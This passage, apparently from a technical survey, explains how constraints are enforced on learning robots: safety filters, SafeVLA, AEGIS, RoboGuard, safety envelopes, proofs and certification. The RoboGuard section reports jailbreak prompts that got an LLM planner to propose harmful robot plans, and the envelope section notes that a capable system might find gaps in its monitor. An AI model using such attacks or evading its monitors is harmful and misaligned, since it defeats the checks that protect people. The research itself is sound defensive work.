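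Small violations remain because a computer updates the command at intervals. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an explanation by the method's developers, compares the problem to moving on a sphere. A point moving along the surface stays on the sphere only if its direction changes continuously. On a sphere of radius 0.5 m, if the point moves at 1 m/s and updates its direction 50 times a second, each 2 cm step takes it about 0.4 mm outward. Without correction, it would be 2 cm outside the sphere after a second, or 2 mm with 500 updates a second. The term −λJ⁺c in the formula corrects this drift.

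The guarantee also depends on a model of the robot. In simulation, Liu and colleagues tested ATACOM with assumed maximum joint speeds from 50% to 150% of the true value. With an accurate value, 0.1% of attempts violated a constraint, mainly because of the 50 Hz update rate and imperfect tracking of commands. Overestimating the speed generally caused more violations, because the arm could not carry out the commands meant to keep it safe. Underestimating it was safer but made the arm hit the puck more slowly, a tradeoff engineers also face when choosing a guaranteed braking deceleration.

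The air hockey experiment had no people within reach. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) extended the method to human-robot interaction by using learned functions for the distance to complicated shapes. People also move, and Liu and colleagues' simulations suggest how much that matters. A point-shaped robot had to cross an area with ten obstacles moving in fixed patterns at up to one and a half times its own top speed. It succeeded in 87% of runs when it had their exact velocities, but in only 24% when ATACOM treated them as stationary at each step. Even with exact velocities, the robot sometimes failed because an obstacle could be faster than it was or several could close in at once. A series of safe steps can lead to a position with no safe step left, which Robohub's article illustrates with a group of predators trapping its prey.

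ATACOM therefore does not replace the protective distance, which already allows for the person walking towards the arm. ATACOM needs little computation because each command takes a few matrix operations and no optimisation.

### Slowing only the motions that approach a limit

In the wall example, an arm 2 cm from the wall moves at 8% of the requested speed whether it is approaching or leaving. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify this symmetry as a reason ATACOM learns slowly. An arm near a limit tends to stay there and collects little experience of anything else.

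Their extension first compensates for any drift and then calculates whether the proposed action would bring the robot closer to each constraint. It ignores the constraints that the action moves away from and slows the robot as usual for the rest. The arm near the wall can then retreat at full speed. With a perfect model, the safety guarantee is unchanged, because the extension relaxes the limits only on motions that increase the distance from a constraint.

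The team tested the extension in simulation on three tasks: air hockey with the KUKA arm, air hockey with a simpler three-joint arm, and a quadrotor following a moving target around an obstacle. Across 15 training runs per method, the extension learned faster than the original ATACOM on all three tasks and generally ended with better performance. Constraint violations were similar or lower overall but somewhat higher early in training, when the robot moved more freely. On the KUKA task, the faster strokes caused small violations because the model left out the motor torques and the low-level controller that turns commands into motion. In a version that learns the constraints from data, the extension helped when the three-joint arm took velocity commands but made no clear difference with acceleration commands.

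## Robots run by vision-language models

SmolVLA, one of the policies that took a block from a person's hand in the previous section, is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA). A VLA takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary words, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", and outputs motions. Developers start with a network already trained on large collections of images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) credits the RT series of models with showing that this works across many tasks. Those models produced each motion as a string of tokens, the units language models use to produce text. The newer π series generates motions by diffusion.

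A speed cap or force limit works on a VLA as it does on any other controller, because the output is still a list of speeds. Constraints that depend on what is in the scene are harder to enforce, whether internal or external.

Proving a property of the network itself is infeasible, partly because of its size. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, has about 7 billion parameters, some 50 times as many as the 138-million-parameter classifier in the 2026 verification competition. A verifier also needs a defined region of inputs to check, which for the collision-avoidance networks was a range of distances and angles. Nobody can describe "every image that shows a child near a knife" as ranges of pixel values.

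An external constraint needs a failure set, and many household rules don't supply one. Take "do not put the knife where the child can reach it". An engineer might try

‖p_knife − p_child‖ ≥ r,

where p is a position and r is the child's reach. But the child can walk, or climb on a chair. The rule should also cover scissors and a hot pan, but not a toy knife. A set of forbidden states may exist in principle, but nobody has a formula for it in terms of positions and speeds.

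*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) describes such cases as questions of whether a robot should do something, not whether it could. In its example, a robot picks up a bag of chips as planned and crushes them. Cameras may not help much here because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain.

### SafeVLA: counting unsafe steps in training

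Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a VLA with a cost budget and a Lagrange multiplier, the method from the section on the simulated car. The main novelty is how they defined cost. They wrote each safety rule as a test that returns 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Some tests look at a single step, such as whether the robot is touching a stove that is switched on. Others need the history of the run, such as whether the robot hit a chair that it had seen earlier but that was no longer in view. The cost of a run is the total over all K rules and L steps:

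CC = Σₖ Σₜ cₖ(sₜ, aₜ).

A history rule adds its 1 at the last step of the violation. The rules cover five kinds of hazard:

- Corners, where the robot gets stuck or collides repeatedly.
- Blind spots, where it hits something it has seen but can no longer see.
- Fragile collections, where it damages objects next to the one it wants.
- Critical points, where it disturbs a precarious object, such as a knife on the edge of a table, and makes it fall.
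- Dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove or exposed wiring, which it must not touch.

The simulator can run these tests because it stores the identity and position of every object. The robot does not have that information, so the network has to learn to recognise the same situations from images. The main advantage of an internal constraint here is that the designers never had to express a hazard in terms of what the robot senses.

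The team built three tasks from a collection of 150,000 simulated indoor scenes. The robot had to find an object across several rooms, pick one up from a surface, or do both (Fetch). They set the budget at 20% of the cost that FLaRe, a method that trains only for task success, had settled at. Each cell gives the success rate and the average cost per run:

| Method | Find | Pick up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
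| SafeVLA | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |
| FLaRe | 82.2%, 12.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 |
| FLaRe with costs subtracted from the reward | 75.0%, 4.8 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 45.0%, 18.2 |
| Starting model, before reinforcement learning | 43.0%, 13.5 | 86.0%, 10.3 | 14.0%, 14.0 |

Across the three tasks, SafeVLA's average cost was 83.58% lower than FLaRe's, and its success rate was about 3 percentage points higher (3.85% in relative terms). The constraint therefore did not measurably reduce the robot's ability on these tasks. One likely reason is that collisions also interfere with the task, since FLaRe's higher-cost runs failed more often.

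On Fetch, the constrained robot still broke a rule about eight times per run, which is high for a robot in a home. That would be within budget, because a fifth of FLaRe's cost in the table is almost nine. The count ignores severity, so bumping a door counts the same as knocking a knife to the floor. Like the other budget methods, this one limits an average and guarantees nothing about a single run.

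The policy's performance depended heavily on the hazards it met in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained it in one-room scenes without the hazards, its cost on the Find task rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and its success rate fell to 64.5%. Unfamiliar colours, lighting and materials together raised the cost on Find only to 3.2, but on Fetch unfamiliar colours alone raised it to 15.3. The most encouraging result came from tasks that the team had made impossible. FLaRe kept colliding with things and averaged a cost of 71.7, while SafeVLA's policy tended to stop moving after a while and averaged 2.2.

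The team also ran the pick-up policy on a real two-armed robot and published videos, but did not report the number of trials. On that robot, separate software converted the camera images into object positions, so the test provides little evidence of whether the network can recognise hazards in real images.

Later work tries to avoid hand-written tests. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a network to estimate a reachability value function, like the quadrotor's V, from images. The training targets come from a vision-language model that scores scenes against a written rubric. Across five benchmarks, the paper reports a 57% lower safety cost and a success rate 0.13 higher than SafeVLA's. A rubric can mention children and knives, but the constraint is only as good as the scoring model's judgement. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026)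 uses a barrier filter only to produce training data. The filter's corrections never reach the motors, and the finished robot runs without the filter.

### AEGIS: from an instruction to an ellipsoid

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, left the VLA unchanged and added a barrier-function filter, AEGIS, after it. The filter needs an obstacle with a position and a shape, which AEGIS derives from the instruction and the images in five steps:

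1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton".
2. A detector finds the object with that name in the image and draws a box around it.
3. Two depth cameras convert the pixels in the box into points in space. To remove stray measurements, the software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre and keeps the largest remaining cluster.
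4. It fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses those points. A second ellipsoid, of fixed size, represents the gripper.
5. The filter changes the VLA's command as little as possible while keeping ḣ ≥ −10h, where h is the gap between the two ellipsoids.

The filter measures the gap by placing a flat plane against the gripper's ellipsoid and calculating the distance from the plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. A positive distance means that the plane separates the two. The filter keeps turning the plane to maximize this distance, because a badly angled plane would underestimate the gap and restrict the arm needlessly.

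The factor of 10 lets the arm come close. A 2 cm gap may shrink at up to 20 cm/s. At 20 commands per second, the gap can shrink by at most half between commands.

The proof covers any command that the VLA could send, so AEGIS passes the replacement test. Hu and colleagues state that the proof assumes the vision-language model has assessed the danger correctly, the filtering of points is precise, and the ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper. Step 3 alone can break the last assumption, because if the points it discards include a real handle, the ellipsoid will not cover it.

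They tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark they made by adding obstacles to 16 simulated tasks from four existing suites. The obstacle stood either near the target or directly in the arm's path. With 50 runs of each of the 32 scenarios, the benchmark has 1,600 runs. These are the results for π₀.₅, a VLA, when it controlled both the position and the rotation of the gripper:

| Suite | Runs without collision: VLA alone | With AEGIS | Task success: VLA alone | With AEGIS |
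|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The filter raised the success rate on three of the four suites, because the unfiltered arm often knocked over obstacles that then hid the target. On the Long suite, whose tasks take the most steps, success fell by 8 points. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle could push the arm into positions rare in the training data, such as unusual heights, from which the VLA did not recover. Römer and colleagues saw the same effect when a barrier filter pushed their arm off its path. A collision did not end a run or count as a failure, so the table does not show how many runs were both successful and free of collisions.

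Despite its proof, AEGIS had a collision in 31% of runs. Hu and colleagues attribute the collisions mainly to perception errors: the model named the wrong object, the detector put it in the wrong place, or the filtering made it too small. In other runs, a part of the arm other than the gripper hit something, which the proof does not cover. Every step has to work. If naming, locating and enclosing the obstacle each succeeded 90% of the time, independently, all three would succeed only 73% of the time.

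The filter takes 0.356 ms per step on a desktop graphics card, less than 2% of the control cycle. That figure must cover only the geometric correction, since a large vision-language model takes far longer to name an object. The robot therefore cannot repeat the naming at every step, and if an obstacle moves in the meantime, its ellipsoid is in the wrong place. Hu and colleagues leave fast-moving obstacles and whole-arm collisions to future work.

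### RoboGuard: formal rules for a plan

Some robots use a language model as a planner. The model picks from a list of actions, such as goto(region_2), and conventional software controls the motion. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks such plans before the robot carries them out.

The designer gives RoboGuard general rules in words. In the experiments, there were three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. The robot supplies a map that lists the regions it can reach and the objects and people in each. A second language model, which never sees the user's instructions, works through the rules one by one and translates them into *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. If the map shows a chemical spill in region 2, the result might be

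□ ¬goto(region_2),

which means "at all times, do not go to region 2". As the robot explores and the map changes, the model writes new formulas. A conventional program then steps through the proposed plan and checks it against all of them. If the plan complies, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it gets a plan that does comply.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposed. The proof does not cover whether the formulas express what the designer meant by "do not harm anyone", which depends on the second language model.

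The main tests used 70 harmful requests in three kinds of simulated environment, for a total of 210 trials per method of attack. The planner refused nearly all the requests when they were stated plainly. With prompts designed to get around its refusals, it produced unsafe plans in up to 92.3% of trials, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. The rate was 5.2% when the attacker could also see RoboGuard's map and formulas. All ten harmless tasks still succeeded. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate there is 8.2%.

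Because the check against the formulas is proved correct, the failures came from missing or wrong formulas. The model sometimes had to recognise, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When it did not write out its reasoning before the formulas, the share of unsafe plans rose from 4.3% to 12.8% in one set of tests. Both language models were GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best available. A newer model might miss fewer hazards, though attackers also have better tools.

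Each check takes one query of about 4,300 tokens, which is practical for a plan that the robot revises occasionally but not for motor commands. Temporal logic over a list of places also cannot express a limit on how fast an arm swings.

### One knife, three ways to fail

Suppose a VLA-controlled arm is clearing a kitchen table with a knife on it while a child stands nearby. A policy trained with SafeVLA's method may have learned to keep knives away from edges, but nobody can prove that it will do so in this kitchen, and its training included no rules about children.

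AEGIS might identify the milk carton as the obstacle. The arm would then keep its gripper clear of the carton, as the proof guarantees, while carrying the knife past the child's hand. Even if AEGIS identified the child as the obstacle, the ellipsoid that represents the gripper has a fixed size and might not cover the blade. RoboGuard could forbid the arm from putting the knife down near the child if the map included the child and the language model identified the danger, but it would not constrain the knife's path.

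The earlier external constraints also relied on assumptions that could fail, such as a minimum braking deceleration or a maximum walking speed, but engineers could measure those quantities and add a margin. No comparable margin protects against naming the wrong object, because that error is not a small change in a number. Engineers could put a barrier around every object, but then the arm could not touch the one it was supposed to pick up.

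### Layers instead of one limit

*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2026) argues that robots run by vision-language models need several layers of protection. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) summarises the paper's three lines of defence: explicit rules in the instructions that the model always receives, safety checks at several stages between request and motion, and training data that include information about safety. The rules and training data are internal constraints, and the checks can be external.

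They argue that whether a movement is safe depends on context. Pouring hot water into a mug is fine, but the same movement over someone's hand is not, so a limit on the movement alone cannot distinguish the two. Robey adds that shutting robots down at predefined limits used to be enough because engineers could anticipate most risks.

Layered safety checks help most when they fail for different reasons. Two checks that each miss 5% of hazards would together miss 0.25% if their errors were independent, but they could miss the same 5% if both depend on the same camera recognising a hand. RoboGuard and AEGIS, for example, both rely on recognition, so combining them would not remove that dependence.

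Barez (2026), a co-author of the paper, goes further in *AI robots can go rogue*, claiming that nobody can build a physical cage around a machine that works out its behaviour as it goes. Factory safety rules assumed that engineers could map an arm's path in advance and fence it off, but a robot told to clean up a spill makes its own plan. Barez still asks for external safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, including a physical emergency brake and zones around people that the robot's arms cannot enter.

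The two positions are compatible, because enforcing a zone around a person does not require predicting the robot's path. The protective distance for factory arms already works this way. The zone requires a sensor that detects people reliably, which is a much narrower task than understanding a kitchen. But it only keeps the robot from touching or getting close to people. It would not stop a robot from leaving a knife within a child's reach, and it would hinder a robot that has to help someone out of bed.

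### The same division for AI in general

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, reviews proposals for external constraints, internal design and actions by society, such as regulation. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across most domains. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider confinement, an external constraint, among the most promising proposals for the medium term. For the long term, they favour two internal approaches, building systems that learn human values and building systems with human-like architectures.

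In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe the problem of the knife and the child on a larger scale. They report that moral philosophers have found no satisfactory formal statement of human values, so nobody can write down every outcome that an AGI must avoid. This makes both approaches difficult, because a designer has to state the goal whether it goes into a filter or a training objective.

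Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, looks for external limits that would work outside robotics. He rejects constant human supervision because people are too slow, and starts instead from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars. Under these rules, a car may follow any driving policy as long as it stays within an envelope of safe positions and speeds. For example, it must be able to stop in time even if the car in front brakes as hard as physically possible. If both cars travel at speed v, the follower reacts after a time ρ and brakes at b, and the leader brakes at a higher rate B, the gap must be at least

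vρ + v²/(2b) − v²/(2B).

If two cars are traveling at 20 m/s, the rear car has a reaction time of 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the minimum safe following distance is 18.3 m. If all cars obey the full set of rules, they provably never collide.

The proof requires a complete model of how the system behaves. Such a model exists for cars, but Manheim notes that none exists for financial markets, where circuit breakers limit how far a price may move. The limit is a rule of thumb unrelated to the causes of a crash, so it gives much weaker protection.

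He proposes a *dynamic safety envelope* as a middle way. An automated monitor, separate from the system it limits, would watch for changes in the situation and adjust the limits, and people would review those adjustments at their own pace. His example is software that bans propaganda accounts and keeps learning from live data. Opponents could feed it messages designed to make it ban innocent users. If the monitor detected a sudden change in the accounts' behaviour, it could pause the software, or exclude the new data from training, until someone had investigated. A regulator could run the monitor, so that the owner would not set the limits on its own software.

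Manheim knew of no such system in 2018 and called the idea a stop-gap that falls short of a guarantee. *Safe AI* (2022) still found very little knowledge of how to construct safety envelopes systematically. It divides situations into known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe. A monitor built from past examples will miss the unknown unsafe situations.

RoboGuard comes close to Manheim's design because a separate model rewrites the limits whenever the map changes, although no person reviews them. It lacks the kind of physical model that lets the envelope for cars hold for any driving policy. An envelope based on rules of thumb or a language model's judgement has gaps, and a capable system trained or prompted to get past it may find them.

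## Why a bound can be proved without examining the learner

The proofs for the self-driving car rules, the quadrotor's filter and the robot arm's path-consistent filter all hold for any controller, and they share one short argument.

### The induction

The function f(x, u, w) gives the robot's state one time step after it carries out command u in state x under disturbance w. The disturbance may be anything within a stated bound W. A command is *allowed* in state x if f(x, u, w) lies in the safe set S for every w in W. By the definition of a safe set, every state in S has at least one allowed command. The filter passes the learned controller's command if it is allowed, and otherwise sends an allowed command from the backup controller.

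Suppose the robot starts in S. If it is in S at step k, an allowed command exists and the filter sends one, so the robot is still in S at step k + 1, whatever the disturbance does. By induction, it is in S at every step. S contains no failure states, so the robot never fails.

The learned controller only proposes commands, and the proof holds for every command it could propose. The proof would still hold if engineers replaced the network at each step with one whose weights depended on everything the robot had experienced so far, which is effectively what online learning does.

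Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, state the same idea in terms of state-command pairs. They call a set of pairs a *control constraint* if every pair in it leads to a state for which the set also contains a pair. A controller restricted to such a set always has an allowed next command, so the robot doesn't have to predict its whole future while moving, because the designer has done that work in advance.

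The proof has seven premises:

- The robot starts in S.
- Its true motion agrees with f, for some disturbance within W.
- The filter knows the state, or a region that certainly contains it.
- The actuators can deliver the command that the filter sends.
- The check finishes before the command is due.
- The backup controller has an allowed command ready in every state of S.
- The failure set includes the harm that people want to prevent.

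### When the premises fail

The robot driving at a wall may travel at up to 2.26 m/s when it is 1.5 m away, if its brakes are guaranteed to provide a deceleration of 2 m/s². On a 5% downhill slope, gravity cancels about 0.5 m/s² of that deceleration, so a robot braking from that speed hits the wall at about 1.1 m/s even though every component works as specified.

The learned controller can also cause such an error, even though it does not appear in the proof. If it repeatedly drives fast and brakes hard, the brakes may overheat and weaken. For the proof to cover every controller, either the state x has to include anything a controller can change, such as brake temperature, or the designer has to assume the weakest brakes any controller could produce.

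*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) studied sensing errors by simulating about 65 small drones at a time on crossing and merging delivery routes. Each drone followed a fixed route, and its learned policy could only hold its speed or raise or lower it by about 2.6 m/s each second. Two drones coming within 100 m of each other counted as a near mid-air collision. The policy was trained with accurate positions, but in the tests an adversary shifted the satellite readings by up to 60 m along each axis and 2 m/s in speed, choosing the shifts that best hid the danger.

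The study compared two safeguards. Both assumed a limit on the error in the readings and calculated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with them. An *action filter* then checked the policy's command against a barrier condition for that situation. An *observation filter* gave the policy the worst-case positions and speeds as input and did not alter its command.

The action filter made no measurable difference to safety. With an assumed error limit of 70% of the maximum, the observation filter reduced near collisions from an average of 0.24 per run to 0.02, but it raised them from 0.02 to 0.08 when the readings were accurate. With an assumed limit of 10% of the maximum, it gave little protection once the real error reached 25%.

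Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to the action filter looking only one second ahead, which disrupted manoeuvres that the policy had learned to carry out over many seconds. They add that only the action filter has a formal guarantee. That guarantee rules out near collisions if all its premises hold, but the filtered drones still had some, so at least one premise was false in these simulations.

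The equations suggest two possible explanations. First, the filter predicts that the neighbouring drone will keep its speed, but that drone runs its own policy and may accelerate. Second, the barrier condition, h(next) ≥ 0.8 h(now), keeps h positive only if it is already positive. If h is −100, a command passes as long as it raises h to at least −80. The filter almost always found a command that passed, but this doesn't show that the drones were in a safe set. With the 70% limit, the worst-case calculation can reduce the apparent separation by 84 m along an axis, so two drones 180 m apart may already appear too close.

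The observation filter worked better in these tests, but it fails the replacement test because a policy that ignored other traffic would also ignore the filter's pessimistic report of it.

A robot can run out of actuator authority even when its sensors are accurate. These drones could not fly slower than 7.5 m/s or leave their routes, so in some encounters they may have had no safe command left. On the X-15, pitch corrections could use up the tail surfaces' range of movement, and a safe set for roll that assumed the full range would then have been wrong.

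A late check is less dangerous if the designer treats it as a refusal. The robot arm with the path-consistent filter can then follow its last verified braking manoeuvre, so a slow computation interrupts the task without letting an unchecked motion through. This works only if the robot has a manoeuvre that ends safely.

### Backups for robots that cannot simply stop

The simulated car's filter only had to look ahead until the car stopped, because a stationary car among fixed obstacles stays safe. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its closest equivalent to stopping is flying in a circle. The circle's radius is v²/(g tan φ) for speed v, gravity g and bank angle φ. At 20 m/s and a bank of 30 degrees, the radius is about 71 m, so the aircraft needs a clear circle about 142 m across, plus room to enter it. It can circle only until its fuel or battery runs out, so a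 complete backup also has to include a landing.

A walking robot that freezes in the middle of a step may topple over. In a simple model, the robot is a single mass that moves at a constant height z on a weightless leg. To come to rest at the end of its next step, it must place its foot a distance v√(z/g) ahead of its centre of mass, where v is its speed and g is gravitational acceleration. For a humanoid with its centre of mass 0.8 m above the ground and moving at 1 m/s, this is about 29 cm. If there is a hole or the edge of a stair at that point, the robot must take more steps, and each one needs a foothold. Even standing still usually requires active balancing, so cutting the power makes a humanoid fall, although it can be a safe response for a factory arm with mechanical brakes.

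Sometimes the designer can accept losing the robot. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (2021), in *ASTM F3269*, describe a cargo drone project at the German Aerospace Center. If the drone crosses a virtual boundary, a backup safety system brings it down before it can reach a populated area.

That backup is acceptable because the failure set includes only harm to people on the ground. If it also included losing the aircraft, the backup itself would cause a failure. The proof cannot show which failure set is right. In the earlier example, AEGIS kept the gripper away from a milk carton but did not keep the knife away from a child.

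### What a proof about the learned controller must cover

The safe set and the learned controller require different statements. For the safe set, the designer has to show:

for every x in S, there is a command u such that f(x, u, w) is in S for every w in W.

To prove that a learned controller is safe without a filter, the designer has to show:

for every x in S and every w in W, f(x, π_θ(x), w) is in S.

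Both proofs rely on the same model of the robot, so errors in f or W can invalidate either one. The second also depends on θ, the weights that training fitted to a finite number of samples. Commands that are correct at those samples may be wrong between them. Engineers needed a verifier to check the collision-avoidance networks over whole regions of inputs, and those results covered single advisories rather than the closed loop of network and aircraft. If the controller uses a camera, π_θ depends on an image instead of x, and the proof also needs a model of every image the camera could produce in each state.

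Each update changes θ, which changes the statement to be proved. Lyapunov-based adaptation doesn't need a new proof after each update because the designer derives the learning rule from the proof. With a general training algorithm, each update may need a new proof.

*From Machine Learning to Robotics* (Roy, Posner and colleagues, 2021) explains why samples are particularly weak evidence for robots. Much of learning theory assumes that training and test data are independent draws from the same distribution, but a robot's data come from wherever it happens to be, its actions affect what it observes next, and the world changes. Exploring some parts of the world also carries a very high penalty, so a robot cannot safely learn about every danger by trying it.

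Roy and colleagues conclude that a learner needs structure that does not come from its data. They describe a spectrum with rigid systems at one end, where designers know everything about the task and surroundings and can guarantee performance. At the other end, the robot has to learn everything, which could make it very general but takes enormous amounts of data. Many successful robots have relied on tight limits on their tasks and environments. For robots that need to do more, they suggest built-in assumptions, such as the laws of physics, and *scaffolding*, a term from child psychology for a teacher's help with tasks just beyond what the learner can do alone.

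A safety filter can provide some of this structure, as it did when the quadrotor learned to fly from free fall. But Roy and colleagues also define a truly autonomous system as one that operates long enough to violate almost every prior assumption. An external bound depends on such assumptions too, so a robot used for years in changing surroundings needs a way to detect when they no longer hold.

### What testing can establish

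Suppose a robot fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and failures in different hours are independent. The probability of no failures in n hours is e^(−λn). If a test ends without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ that would make this result only 5% likely:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

To show that the failure rate is below one per million hours, engineers need 3 million hours of testing without a failure. This would take one robot 342 years of continuous operation, or 1,000 robots 125 days. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. The calculation assumes that the test conditions match the conditions of use.

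Updating the controller resets the count, because the earlier hours were logged on a different controller. If the fleet of 1,000 receives new weights every week, each version accumulates 168,000 hours. Even a week without failures shows only that the failure rate is below about one per 56,000 hours. The networks on the F-15 updated their weights 80 times a second, so no version lasted long enough to test. Engineers could test the whole learning process instead, but each independent trial would have to be a complete learning run from the beginning.

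External bounds also need testing, because engineers have to measure braking deceleration and sensor errors. Those measurements remain valid when the controller changes, unless the new controller alters the conditions under which they were made, for example by overheating the brakes.

### Learning steps that preserve a proof

For some simple controllers, engineers can tell in advance which kinds of learning will keep a proof valid. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011; first published in 2000) studies robots and software whose plans are diagrams of states joined by arrows, each labelled with the actions that move the agent from one state to the next. A program called a *model checker* can prove properties of such a plan by searching every state the plan can reach.

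In Gordon's example, a distant rover on another planet passes samples to a second rover, which delivers them to a lander. One property is that the second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting to Earth. Another is that whenever the distant rover hands over samples, the lander eventually receives something. A plan can change in several ways:

| Change to the plan | "Never" properties | "Eventually" properties |
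|---|---|---|
| Delete an arrow, or remove actions from its label | Preserved | Preserved |
| Move actions to another existing arrow from the same state | Preserved | May fail |
| Make the agent stay in its current state instead of moving on | Preserved | May fail |
| Add an arrow, or add actions to its label | May fail | May fail |

Deleting an action is safe because it only removes sequences of actions, and every remaining sequence already satisfied the property. If the lander's transmitter breaks, the agent can delete the transmit action without another check. But making an agent stay in its current state can break a property that requires something to happen eventually, because the agent might wait there forever.

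When a change might break a property, Gordon's faster methods check only what the change could affect. The experiments used three agents with 45 states each, or 91,125 joint states. After a random change to one transition, the faster methods cut the average checking time from 0.40 s to less than 0.002 s for "never" properties, and from 0.77 s to 0.09 s for "eventually" properties.

The largest speed-up came after actions were added to an arrow. A full check of an "eventually" property took 48 minutes on average, while a specialised check of the added actions took about 6 microseconds, nearly half a billion times faster. This comparison overstates the specialised check's advantage, because the full check also listed all the violations, more than 12,000 on average. The specialised check never approves a plan that breaks the property, but it can reject one that satisfies it. With 25 states per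 agent, 33% of its answers were false alarms.

These results do not carry over directly to neural networks. Changing one weight usually alters the output for many inputs, and the form of the update does not show that it has only removed behaviour. A safety filter works outside the network, deleting unsafe commands from the network's output.

Gordon also notes that an agent could block a forbidden action at run time instead of changing and rechecking its plan, but there would then be no assurance that the plan still works well without that action. Deletion can also leave a plan with no possible sequences, which breaks no rules but is useless, so the learner has to check that at least one sequence remains.

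### Finding the safe set is the hard part

A set of states can be easy to prove safe but have no practical use. In the example of the robot driving toward a wall, the set of parked states is safe if the brakes hold, but a filter based on this set would never let the robot move.

A larger set requires the designer to show that the robot can escape from more states. Finding the largest set, as in the quadrotor's game against the worst disturbance, is a separate control problem that can be as hard as the task the network was trained for. Massiani and colleagues note that the methods for computing such sets are often too demanding even for offline calculation. Proofs about external bounds are therefore easy in a limited sense, since commands are easy to check but a set that leaves the robot enough freedom may be hard to find.

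Massiani and colleagues show that a constraint doesn't have to exclude every unsafe action if designers know which policy they are constraining. Suppose the speed limit at some distance from the wall is 1.63 m/s and the policy always proposes 2 m/s there. A projecting filter replaces the proposal with the nearest permitted speed, so the constraint has to exclude unsafe speeds up to 2.37 m/s, which are closer to 2 m/s than the limit is. It could wrongly permit 3 m/s without causing harm, because the filter would still select 1.63 m/s.

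In a test of this, a simulated toy vehicle with one state variable and one command learned its constraint from experience. With a fixed policy, 196 samples were enough to learn a controller whose commands differed from the best safe ones by an average of 2% of the command range. The learned constraint was 43% smaller than the full set of safe state-command pairs, but the controller still came that close. The vehicle failed four times while learning. With a policy that chose commands at random, the constraint had to cover nearly the whole set.

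Checking the constraint only on commands that the present controller proposes gives up the main advantage of the induction proof, which is that it holds for every controller. If further training makes the policy propose 3 m/s, the constraint's mistake, harmless until then, causes a crash. To hold for every controller, the bound has to exclude every unsafe command, including those that the present controller would never propose.

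### How standards and law treat learning systems

Aviation authorities traditionally require *design-time assurance*, which is evidence that engineers developed and tested each component to a set standard before it flew. This evidence may not be available for a learned autopilot. The standards organisation ASTM offers *run-time assurance* as an alternative in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), written mainly for unmanned aircraft.

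Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped write the standard, describe the arrangement in a paper based on its draft. Like the Simplex architecture, the arrangement has a monitor, a switch and a trusted backup, called a recovery function in the standard. These parts must meet the level of assurance that the untrusted function would otherwise have needed. For example, if an error in an untrusted autopilot could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the highest level, but the autopilot need not.

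The draft also requires that, at every point where the untrusted function operates, a monitor can detect misbehaviour in time and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designer has to add it or prohibit operation there. The induction needs an allowed command to exist at every step, and this rule makes that a certification requirement.

One of the standard's examples is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, with the pilot as a second backup behind the recovery function. A pilot needs reliable instruments to serve as a backup, as Flight 3-65 showed. ASTM lists as a benefit that the untrusted function can be upgraded after certification with minimal change to the approval. This makes sense because the safety case, like the proof, does not depend on the function's internals.

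The European Union's Machinery Regulation treats learned safety functions more strictly than other learned functions. Its category of higher-risk products includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning", and machines with such safety systems built in, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. Nemko Digital, a certification company, says that manufacturers need an independent body to assess these products and cannot self-certify.

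For a factory arm, this distinction depends on which component is learned. If a learned policy chooses the arm's motions while a laser scanner and conventional electronics stop it near people, the safety function does not learn, so the policy should not place the arm in this category. If a network that keeps learning decides whether a person is present, the safety function itself is self-evolving. It is less clear whether the category covers a network whose weights are frozen before sale. Nemko Digital's summary includes any AI system that performs a safety function, which is broader than "self-evolving" suggests.

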